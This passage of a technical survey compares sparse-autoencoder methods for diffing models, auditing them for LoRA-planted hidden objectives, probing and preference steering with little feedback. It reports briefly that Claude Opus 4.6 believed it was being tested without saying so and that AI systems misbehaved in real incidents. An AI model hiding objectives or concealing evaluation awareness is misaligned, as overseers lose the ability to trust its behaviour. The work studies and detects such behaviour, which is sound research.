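Only the non-shared features can reduce this error. The training text includes replies written by each model, which makes the differences easier to learn.

The researchers tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, such as giving risky financial advice or believing that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake. In all ten, it found a feature that controlled or clearly reflected the behaviour. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five. As a control, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama, and every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This control is easy because the copies have identical activations, and two models trained from different seeds would be a harder one.

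For most of the planted behaviours, steering the original model along the feature's direction also produced the behaviour. The original model could therefore already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning made the model use it. In such cases, "exclusive" may mean only that one model normally uses the feature and the other doesn't. To find out whether two models respond alike to steering, a developer has to steer both.

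### Auditing a model against a panel

A developer can also compare a new model with several older ones at once. Wu and Che do this with their shared dictionary, which they call a Reference Feature Atlas. The models it was trained on are the panel. Whatever the new model's fitted decoder D can't rebuild is the residual,

r(t) = x(t) − Dz(t)

where z(t) is the list of feature activities from the panel. A second SAE, trained on r(t), gives features for what the atlas missed.

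To test this, Wu and Che used LoRA to plant three hidden objectives in both Mistral and Qwen: advertising a fictional dessert, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They generated transcripts that displayed each objective and control transcripts that did not, trained the residual SAE on both sets, and ranked its features by how much more active they were when the objective was present. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three per model. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder trained on two models.

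The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of subtracting the atlas. The residual SAE learned from a few hundred transcripts, many of them about the planted objective, while each of the other two methods trained on 400 million tokens. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts would be a fairer baseline. An auditor who reads the top 20 features would also usually find a feature ranked 12th.

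The residual contains more than exclusive features. The atlas missed 73% of the variance in Qwen when Qwen was held out, but it still missed 53% when Qwen was in the panel, so most of the missed variance may come from the limits of the dictionary. The residual could therefore include concepts that every model in the panel has.

Wu and Che also steered the models away from the planted objectives. At the strongest setting, the rate at which the objectives appeared fell from 100% to zero. The controls stayed at zero, where they had started, which provides little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che acknowledge that the steering can make answers generic.

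### Planted and natural differences

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know what a method should find, so they can count what it misses and compare it with other methods. The results show that these methods can find a narrow, consistent trait if the auditor already has prompts that bring it out. Natural traits may be weaker, more spread out, or confined to situations that nobody has thought to test. Kassem and colleagues may have seen a sign of this difficulty in a model that acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering the feature they found had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

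Wu and Che's natural case is harder to judge because there is no known answer. They found a group of residual features in Qwen related to emergency powers and law and order. Suppressing these features reduced political refusals from 100% to 64% on prompts chosen because Qwen always refused them, and reduced law-and-order framing from 100% to 42% on a similar set. This is evidence that the features affect behaviour, but nobody can tell how many other political traits the audit missed. The finding also depends on the panel, whose four models all came from Western developers. With another Chinese model in the panel, the same features might have become part of the atlas.

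An audit of the residual can miss flattery if every model in the panel flatters its users, because the atlas can represent flattery as an ordinary shared feature. A more realistic test for flattery that only the large model has would be to train it into that model at several strengths, in a small share of replies and alongside ordinary fine-tuning, and to give the auditor no prompts designed to reveal it. The weakest flattery the auditor still finds would show how strong flattery must be for a failed search to rule it out.

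## Whether sparse features reduce the number of labels needed

Even with a perfect map between two models' features, a developer still has to infer from a hundred judgements that people dislike flattery. According to premise 4, a few labels can be enough because preferences depend on only a few features.

### The case for few labels

If people's judgements depend on k of the F features in a dictionary, and k is much smaller than F, the minimum number of one-bit labels needed to identify those features grows roughly as k log(F/k). With 16,384 features, the minimum is 14 labels for one relevant feature and about 63 for five. Doubling the size of the dictionary adds only one label per relevant feature. Real methods need more labels than this, but for some, such as logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, the number grows at about the same rate as long as the features aren't too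 strongly correlated.

A dense probe may need far more labels than a sparse one, because it has one weight for each number in the activation (3,584 in Gemma-2-9B). With that many weights, it can normally fit any labelling of 3,584 texts, even a random one, so a perfect fit to a hundred labels is no evidence that it has learned anything. In the worst case, the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. But it can often learn from far fewer, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the usual penalty on large weights makes the probe rely mostly on the directions with the most variation.

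The sparse argument also assumes that the dictionary contains the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. If a preference depended on three features, and each had an independent 9% chance of being in the dictionary, all three would be present less than 0.1% of the time. The 9% figure probably depends on how the data are built, since SAEs recovered most of the planted directions almost perfectly in Gerasimov and colleagues' simpler experiment.

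Splitting is also a problem. If the dictionary has five narrow flattery features instead of one broad one, the minimum number of labels rises from 14 to 63. There is also less evidence for each feature. If ten of 50 labelled replies are flattering, the broad feature fires in all ten, but each narrow one fires in about two.

### Chance correlations

With many features and few labels, some features will match the labels by luck. The correlation between an unrelated feature and N labels is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The largest of F independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations from the mean, so the largest chance correlation is roughly

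√(2 ln F / N)

For 16,384 unrelated features, this gives:

| Labels | Largest chance correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 250 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |

The formula is approximate and gives values that are too high when N is small. A more exact calculation for normally distributed features gives about 0.55 at 50 labels. The formula also treats the features as independent. Real features often fire together, and many won't fire at all in 50 replies, so the effective number of features is smaller and the chance correlations are somewhat lower. But features that really do accompany flattery, such as one for exclamation marks, will correlate with the labels no matter how many labels there are.

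Suppose the true flattery feature has a correlation of 0.4 with people's judgements. With 50 labels, about 65 of the 16,384 unrelated features would correlate at least that strongly by chance. With 250 labels, probably none would. Researchers have tried steering with SAE features using 50 to 250 examples. Even if researchers first read the feature descriptions and narrowed the dictionary to 200 plausible candidates, the largest chance correlation at 50 labels would still be about 0.46, above the true feature's 0.4.

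The two arguments are less opposed than they look. For a feature with a true correlation of ρ to equal the best chance correlation, N has to be about

2 ln F / ρ²

This number also grows only with the logarithm of F, as in the optimistic argument, but it depends heavily on how strongly a single feature predicts the judgement. The formula gives about 20 labels for a perfect predictor, 121 for a correlation of 0.4 and 485 for a correlation of 0.2. If ten independent features contribute equally, the squared correlation of each is at most 1/10, so the formula gives at least 194 labels. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, correlations shrink to 0.6 of their former size, and the 121 labels become about 340. A hundred labels could therefore be enough for a preference that depends on one or two strong features, but not for one that depends on many weak ones.

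### A test on 113 datasets

We can't work out from the formulas how real features compare with real dense probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some were simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others were harder, such as whether one sentence logically implies another or whether a headline made the front page.

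They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and read the activation at the last token, about halfway through the model. For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. They picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. This step can select features that differ only by chance. The dense baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

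Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a "quiver" of baseline methods improved results on test data. For each task, they used separate validation data to choose one method from the quiver, because choosing the best of many methods on the test data would reward luck.

| Condition | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the total |
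| Label noise | From none to half of the training labels corrupted |
| Changed test data | Eight tasks with, for example, translated prompts |

With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. With scarce data or imbalanced classes, adding them brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. For label noise and changed test data, the validation examples would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with noisy labels and often did worse on changed data. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, but the researchers did not test changed data on that model.

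The scarce-data result is the most relevant to limited feedback because its training sizes range from 10 to 500 labels. The quiver is an imperfect test at the low end of that range. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores. The researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so any real advantage should have shown up, but the tie-break also preferred probes with 128 features over those with 16. Selecting 128 features using 20 or 50 labels picks up many chance correlations, even if the L1 penalty later removes some of them. A probe limited to one or two features would have been a fairer test of the argument for sparse features. The tasks also involve judging single texts, whereas preference labelling involves choosing the better of two replies.

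A feature can fit the labels almost perfectly and still be the wrong one. In one task, spotting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase. A flattery feature picked from English judgements could likewise miss flattery in French.

SAE features helped reveal likely labelling errors in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers noticed that one feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels and seemed to be right. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their verdicts disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single feature matched the models' verdicts more often than a 128-feature probe did, and both matched them much more often than logistic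 regression. A probe with only one feature has little capacity to fit the labellers' mistakes. Across all the sentences, though, the methods were about equally accurate, and logistic regression could also be used to find the suspicious labels.

### Why other studies favoured SAE features

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using the same family of SAEs. They classified jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), harmful prompts and toxic comments in five languages. The SAE features scored above 0.8 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight, and often beat both a dense probe and a simple word-count method.

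The SAE features and the dense probe in that comparison were based on different information. Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's activity over every token in the text, then recorded only whether the total was above 1. The dense probe used only the last token's activation. An insult early in a long comment still counts toward the feature totals, but the last token's activation may retain little of it. The advantage could therefore come from using the whole text rather than from the SAE.

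In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a small advantage for SAE features on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They took each feature's highest activity across the text, and for the baseline they took the highest value of each coordinate of the activation. This method suits features much better than coordinates. A feature's peak can mean that a concept appeared somewhere in the text, but a coordinate's peak usually means little because concepts don't line up with single coordinates.

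Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that also reads every token. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

Σ w_t (x_t · v), where w_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v determines the score at that token. They compared how often SAE probes won:

| SAE probe reads | Dense baseline reads | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
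| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen by validation | Either, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent gain from pooling disappears once the baseline can pool too. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs misled them several times, and that the gains vanished each time they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also tried binarising the features, as Gallifant and colleagues did, but it didn't help significantly. Flattery is often spread over a whole reply, so a test of a flattery feature against a dense probe should apply both to the whole reply.

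### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and expected probes on SAE features to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a dense probe might rely on accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe on a few meaningful features would detect the concept itself.

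The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. The test set included new jailbreaks and harmful-looking prompts with harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The dense probe was almost perfect even on the prompts from other sources, with an AUC of about 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the prompts from other sources. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

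The SAE's reconstructions were missing some of the relevant information. When a dense probe was trained on them instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so checking the SAE only on familiar prompts would barely have revealed the loss.

This experiment doesn't directly test whether features save labels, because it used far more labels than limited feedback allows. With 4,046 labels, chance correlations are below 0.1, so they can't explain why the SAE probes fell behind. The more likely problem is the assumption that the right features exist and are few. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of three causes: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some, and it may represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones. Flattery could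 be similar, because whether praise is flattery depends partly on whether the user deserved it.

SAE features did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such giveaways also improved the data for the dense probe, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in another dataset with an ordinary probe, by looking at the text on which it scored highest. Smith and colleagues also point out that checking data with an SAE doesn't require one for the model that will use the data, because the flaw is in the text. A developer could therefore screen a hundred preference pairs with a small model's SAE before using them on a large model, without matching features between the two models.

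The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one of its tools. By December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems directly.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models think at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading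 their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know why.

This is a change of goals rather than a verdict on SAEs. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme were still developing a new kind of SAE in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). But there is now an alternative to SAEs for reading activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The method needs no human labels and has no fixed list of features. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't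 say so.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept most of the negative results on SAEs in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that SAEs do badly when researchers already know the concept and want to detect it or steer with it, but do well when researchers want to find out which concepts matter. The poor results on known concepts are not very surprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from, so a dense probe has at least as much information to work with. Researchers can also ask a language model to look for a known concept. On the 500 concepts in AxBench, both logistic regression and prompting detected concepts better than SAE features did.

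An SAE is useful for producing a list of candidate concepts, which neither of those alternatives does. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe work in which researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, picked the features that best predicted an outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracted, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting or topic models did. When some of the same researchers applied SAEs to human preference data, they found patterns that few developers would have thought to test for. Annotators often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

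A developer who already knows that users dislike flattery has little need for an SAE to detect it. They can ask a language model which replies are flattering, or train a dense probe and use it to label more replies. An SAE could help a developer who has a hundred judgements but doesn't know what explains them, because that developer is looking for an unknown concept.

Chance correlations are still a problem for discovery, however. The headline study used a large labelled dataset, while a list drawn from 50 judgements would consist mostly of coincidences. But once a concept has been described, it can be checked without the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that an unreliable feature can still suggest a good hypothesis, because researchers can mark the concept in the text directly and test whether it predicts the outcome. A language model can do the marking, but the test requires some new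 human judgements. These provide much stronger evidence than the first batch, because they test one idea instead of 16,384. With 50 new judgements, an unrelated concept has only a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.28 in either direction.

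## Steering a model with tens or hundreds of examples

A developer with a few hundred preference pairs can use them to steer a model without changing its weights. The simplest way needs no SAE. As with Chen and colleagues' language directions, the developer takes an average difference in activations, here between the preferred and rejected responses in N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (x_preferred − x_rejected)

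The developer then steers with v, which we can call a dense direction because it usually changes every number in the activation. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the usual SAE version, in which the developer compares how active each feature is on positive and negative examples, picks the features whose activity differs most, and adds or subtracts their directions.

### The same edit for every prompt

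The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates the results of the SAE version as mixed, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) finds no clear advantage over other methods in comparable settings. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) got somewhat better results in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They tested four ways of choosing SAE features on three tasks and two models, and all four beat a dense direction in five of the six combinations. For example, when they steered Gemma-2-2B away from toxic text, the dense direction succeeded 71% of the time and the SAE features 71% to 74%, depending on how the features were chosen. On Llama-2-7B, the dense direction succeeded 68% of the time and the SAE features 72% to 81%.

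These gains fit poorly with premise 4 because they required many features. Liu and colleagues tried sets of 100 to 1,500, and success generally rose at first and then levelled off. The ranking was also unreliable. When they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of the mixed sets steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave a useful feature with a low score because other features for the same concept fire more. Some high scores are also odd, since three of the five top-ranked features for reducing toxicity had descriptions about creativity in the arts, values in relationships and medical test results.

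A fixed edit also can't adapt to the request, and better ranking wouldn't solve this. An edit that reduces praise may suit feedback on a business plan but not a wedding toast. *CorrSteer* (2025), which chooses features by how well their activity predicts success at a task, names this as a limitation of its method and adds that a maths problem may need different steering at different steps.

### How DSPA builds its map

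In *DSPA* (March 2026), Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues make the edit depend on the prompt. They use two SAEs with about 16,000 features each. One reads the prompt at an early layer (layer 7 in Gemma-2-2B) and the other edits the reply at a late one (layer 24), because earlier work suggested that late features have more influence on what a model writes. Before any steering, they build a table that links features of prompts to features of replies:

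1. For each prompt, compute the share of tokens on which input feature i fires. If this share is high compared with the other prompts in the data, open a "gate" by setting g_i = 1. Otherwise g_i = 0.
2. For each output feature j, take the share of tokens in the preferred response on which it fires and subtract the share in the rejected response. Call the difference Δ_j.
3. Average the products over all N pairs:

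A_ij = (1/N) Σ g_i Δ_j

A is called the conditional-difference map. A negative entry for prompt feature i and output feature j means that, on prompts with feature i, feature j fires more in the responses people reject than in the ones they prefer. The method does not require gradient descent.

A miniature version has two input features, one for requests for feedback and one for requests for instructions, and two output features, flattery and caveats. Suppose we have three preference pairs:

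| Prompt | Feedback gate | Instructions gate | Δ flattery | Δ caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you think of my poem?" | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| "How do I fix a dripping tap?" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| "Is my essay good, and how do I improve it?" | 1 | 1 | −0.15 | 0 |

The entry for feedback and flattery is (−0.30 − 0.15)/3 = −0.15. The whole map is

| | Flattery | Caveats |
|---|---|---|
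| Feedback | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Instructions | −0.05 | −0.10 |

If we can suppress only one output feature, the map selects flattery when someone asks for feedback and caveats when someone asks for instructions. A fixed edit would have to use the plain averages of Δ, which are −0.15 for flattery and −0.05 for caveats, so it would suppress flattery everywhere and leave the plumbing advice full of warnings. Suppressing both everywhere would remove caveats from feedback on poems, where people wanted more of them.

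The entry of −0.05 for instructions and flattery comes entirely from the essay prompt, which opened both gates. Nobody who asked only for instructions objected to flattery. Wedgwood and colleagues show that this mixing occurs whenever two gates tend to open together. They tried correcting for it, but their scores fell slightly.

### How DSPA edits a reply

For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 input features that fire on the largest share of tokens, adds up their rows of A, and chooses the 16 output features with the lowest totals. Then, at each token of the reply, it lowers the activity of every chosen feature that is already active:

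z_j → max(z_j − αM, 0)

Here M is the largest activity of any output feature at that token, and α is 0.2. If M is 10, a flattery feature with an activity of 3 drops to 1, one with an activity of 1.5 drops to 0, and an inactive one stays at 0. The method can also boost the features with the highest totals, but boosting alone worked poorly, and boosting strongly made replies much worse because boosted activities have no upper limit. The main experiments therefore only suppress features.

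The edits depend less on the prompt than this description suggests. When Wedgwood and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the opening questions of a benchmark with topics ranging from coding to roleplay, every feature the method suppressed came from the same list of 50. The prompt determined only which 16 of those features the method suppressed.

### Results with all the data

The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with responses rated by an AI model rather than people. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 1 to 10. "Base" is the model before any of these methods is applied, and "static SAE" suppresses or boosts the same features for every prompt.

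| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |
| Dense direction | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
| Static SAE | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |

DSPA improves all three models and roughly matches DPO on the two Gemma models, but DPO does much better on Qwen. Static SAE steering makes every model worse. Choosing features by prompt may not fully explain the difference between DSPA and static steering, because the static version also used a larger strength setting (0.5), the only one the paper reports for it. A static version that suppressed 16 features at DSPA's strength, and only where they were already active, would isolate the effect of choosing features by prompt.

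On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer, DSPA raised the win rate from 17.5% to 19.3% on Gemma-2-2B and from 13.5% to 17.8% on Qwen. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the win rate from 21.1% to 20.0%, while an instruction placed before the prompt, which needs no preference data, reached 22.5%.

### Results with 250 pairs

The more important test for limited feedback used only 250 pairs. It added RAHF-SCIT, a method from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (2023) that learns how activations differ between preferred and rejected responses, then fine-tunes the model to reproduce the difference. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score, then the AlpacaEval win rate. The base models' scores are unchanged because they use none of the pairs.

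| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.91 / 17.5% | 4.39 / 21.1% | 4.12 / 13.5% |
| DSPA | 3.95 / 16.8% | 4.82 / 21.3% | 4.69 / 18.2% |
| RAHF-SCIT | 3.71 / 19.1% | 4.63 / 22.6% | 4.52 / 23.5% |
| DPO | 3.91 / 15.4% | 4.10 / 16.5% | 4.34 / 16.8% |
| Dense direction | 3.97 / 15.8% | 4.47 / 20.6% | 4.51 / 14.3% |

On MT-Bench, DSPA is the best method for the two larger models. It keeps 0.43 of its 0.63-point gain on Gemma-2-9B and 0.57 of its 0.74-point gain on Qwen. DPO with 250 pairs makes Gemma-2-9B worse than the unmodified model. DSPA's results are good for a method that trains no weights in the language model.

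On the small model, Gemma-2-2B, however, DSPA's gain shrinks from 0.48 points to 0.04, and the dense direction does as well or slightly better. The paper's text states that both DSPA and RAHF-SCIT outperform DPO and the dense direction when data are scarce, but RAHF-SCIT has the lowest MT-Bench score on this model. RAHF-SCIT beats DSPA on AlpacaEval for all three models, but it lowers some other scores. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Gemma-2-2B scored 68.8% after RAHF-SCIT and 74.2% with DSPA.

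Wedgwood and colleagues also varied the number of pairs, and report that DSPA's score stays stable down to 100 pairs while RAHF-SCIT's falls sharply. They ran this test only on Gemma-2-2B, where DSPA had gained almost nothing from 250 pairs. A method that didn't change the model at all would be just as stable. The same test on Gemma-2-9B or Qwen would be much more informative, because DSPA does improve the score on those models, and the test could show whether that gain shrinks with fewer pairs.

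Their theory doesn't show that 100 pairs are enough either. They prove that, with F output features and N pairs on which a gate is open, every estimate in that gate's row is within √(2 ln(2F/δ)/N) of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 16,384 features, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.52, which is large for values that lie between −1 and 1. Real errors should be far smaller, since most features fire on few tokens.

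The MT-Bench results also make DSPA look slightly better than it is. Wedgwood and colleagues compared layers, steering strengths and numbers of features on MT-Bench, using a cheaper judge, and acknowledge that they tuned DPO less. They did not use AlpacaEval for those comparisons, and on AlpacaEval, DSPA with 250 pairs clearly improves on the base model only for Qwen.

### Dense directions also settle quickly

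Dense steering directions can also be stable at 100 pairs, so such stability would not be specific to SAEs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed dense directions for 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using pairs in which the same question has an answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For most behaviours, a direction from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised it above 0.95. The smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates the agreement. *VSPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a direction's effect, which improved quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then began to level off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) is a partial exception. In its tests, directions kept improving with more examples because they tolerated stronger steering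 before the text became incoherent.

All three used pairs written to bring out one trait. The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways at once, so finding a dense direction for "what people prefer" probably takes more pairs.

A stable direction can still steer badly. Braun found that steering worked best for behaviours whose individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and that these directions also stabilised fastest. A developer can therefore quickly check for this agreement before steering by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. If a hundred pairs about flattery point in very different directions, one direction is unlikely to capture what people object to.

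### Alignment or style?

DSPA edits individual features, so we can look at what it changes. Wedgwood and colleagues took the 50 features that the map for Gemma-2-9B most often marks for suppression, the 50 it most often marks for boosting, and 50 random ones. They used GPT-5-mini to describe each feature and sort it by function.

| Category | Suppress | Boost | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse | 34 | 28 | 15 |
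| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

"Discourse" covers language that manages a conversation, such as polite openings, hedges and filler. It accounts for 34 of the 50 suppressed features, compared with 15 of the random ones. Few of the suppressed features are about the topic of a reply. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) learns to steer features from the same UltraFeedback data and relies mainly on features for the layout of a reply, which is also a matter of style.

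The descriptions are too rough to show which style people prefer. For example, the suppress list has "polite opening phrases that frame what follows", while the boost list has "polite explanatory framing phrases introducing clarification or help". Only one feature in either list directly concerns safety. GPT-5-mini described it as firing on illegal or clearly harmful activities, but before the researchers adapted the SAE to chat data, the same feature number had a description about hedging and confusion. No person checked the descriptions, and the researchers ran no safety benchmark.

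Part of the emphasis on style may come from DSPA counting the tokens on which a feature fires. Suppose a feature for dangerous advice fires on one token in 200 in every rejected response and never in a preferred one. It predicts the label perfectly, yet its Δ is only −0.005. A filler feature that fires on 10% of tokens in rejected responses and 9% in preferred ones has a Δ of −0.01, so it ranks higher. Counting the responses in which a feature fires, instead of the tokens, would reverse the order.

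The data matter too, because a label can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the two responses. If both responses to a medical question recommend the same dose, the label can't reveal a preference about doses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find how paired responses differ in seven preference datasets. Two of the datasets gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, but collected responses differently. PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. The other dataset asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and those differed more in content. Some datasets do record preferences about substance. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, going along with a violent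 or illegal request lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points.

The benchmark gains are mixed evidence on whether the answers got better or only smoother in style. On Gemma-2-2B, with all the data, the gains come entirely from roleplay (4.05 to 6.60) and writing (4.17 to 6.05), while the other six categories together got slightly worse. On Gemma-2-9B, all eight categories improved, and extracting information from a text improved most. An automated judge might reward a smoother style in any category, so even gains in all eight don't prove that the answers got better. Longer replies don't explain the gains, since the Gemma models' replies on AlpacaEval became slightly shorter.

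Preferences about style are legitimate, and DSPA could help a developer whose users are tired of filler. But style is not usually what worries people about alignment. *SteerRM* (2026) even treats preferences for style and formatting as biases, and uses SAE features to remove them from reward models. DSPA might well suppress a flattering conversational opening such as "What a brilliant question!", but it is much less likely to stop a model from agreeing with a mistaken proof.

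### Data that the count of 250 leaves out

Wedgwood and colleagues started from models already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, which has about 170,000 comparisons, so the results depend on more than the 250 pairs. Such fine-tuning usually trains a model to imitate the preferred responses. If it did here, the models had already learned from those labels before DSPA was applied. Every method in the comparison started from the same models, so the ranking is fair. But the experiment doesn't show what effect 250 judgements would have on a model that had no earlier feedback.

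They also fine-tuned both SAEs on HH-RLHF conversations, using the preferred and rejected responses alike. This uses the text but not the labels, so it requires no judgements if suitable conversations already exist. In a cheaper version of MT-Bench, suppression on Gemma-2-9B scored 3.48 with the fine-tuned SAEs, up from 3.04 with the public ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the fine-tuned and public SAEs tied when scores were averaged over suppressing, boosting and both. Training the public SAEs had already taken a great deal of unlabelled text. *From Weights to Activations* notes that training sets of eight billion activations or more are common.

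Building the map for Gemma-2-9B took 46 minutes on one GPU, compared with almost nine hours for RAHF-SCIT. The 46 minutes do not include training the SAEs.

Choosing the settings also requires judgements, even if a language model supplies them. Jørgensen and Hansen, who got SAE steering to work nearly as well as light fine-tuning, tried 20 strengths for each feature and generated 20 replies at each strength, so GPT-4o graded 400 replies per feature. They also used only topic tags that appeared on at least 50 forum posts. For preferences that a language model can't judge, such as which of two answers about a drug interaction is dangerous, people would have to do this grading.

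The UltraFeedback labels came from an AI model. As a check, Wedgwood and colleagues also built maps from 1,000 pairs in each of two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. In the cheaper test, these maps worked about as well as the UltraFeedback map, and all of them beat the base models. This is encouraging, but 1,000 pairs is twice the most that counts as limited feedback.

### Steering from 50 examples with comments

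Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, went down to 50 examples. ("Sparse" in their title refers to the feedback.) Instead of preference labels they used written comments, which can carry much more than one bit each. For each annotator or point of view, they ran a model on 50 inputs with the comment in the prompt and again without it, and averaged the difference in SAE activities:

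s = (1/50) Σ (z_with − z_without)

They then added s to the SAE's activities on new inputs that had no comments. Their method is static, since every input gets the same s. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with public SAEs, using three tasks: predicting how people in different countries answer opinion surveys, and detecting hate speech and misinformation under legal definitions. The survey scores measure the distance between predicted and real distributions of answers, so lower is better. The detection scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and higher is better.

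| Task | Model | No feedback | Three examples in the prompt | Steering from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | Llama | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Opinion surveys | Gemma | 0.414 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Hate speech | Llama | 15.3 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| Hate speech | Gemma | 36.8 | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| Misinformation | Llama | 16.1 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Misinformation | Gemma | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.8 |

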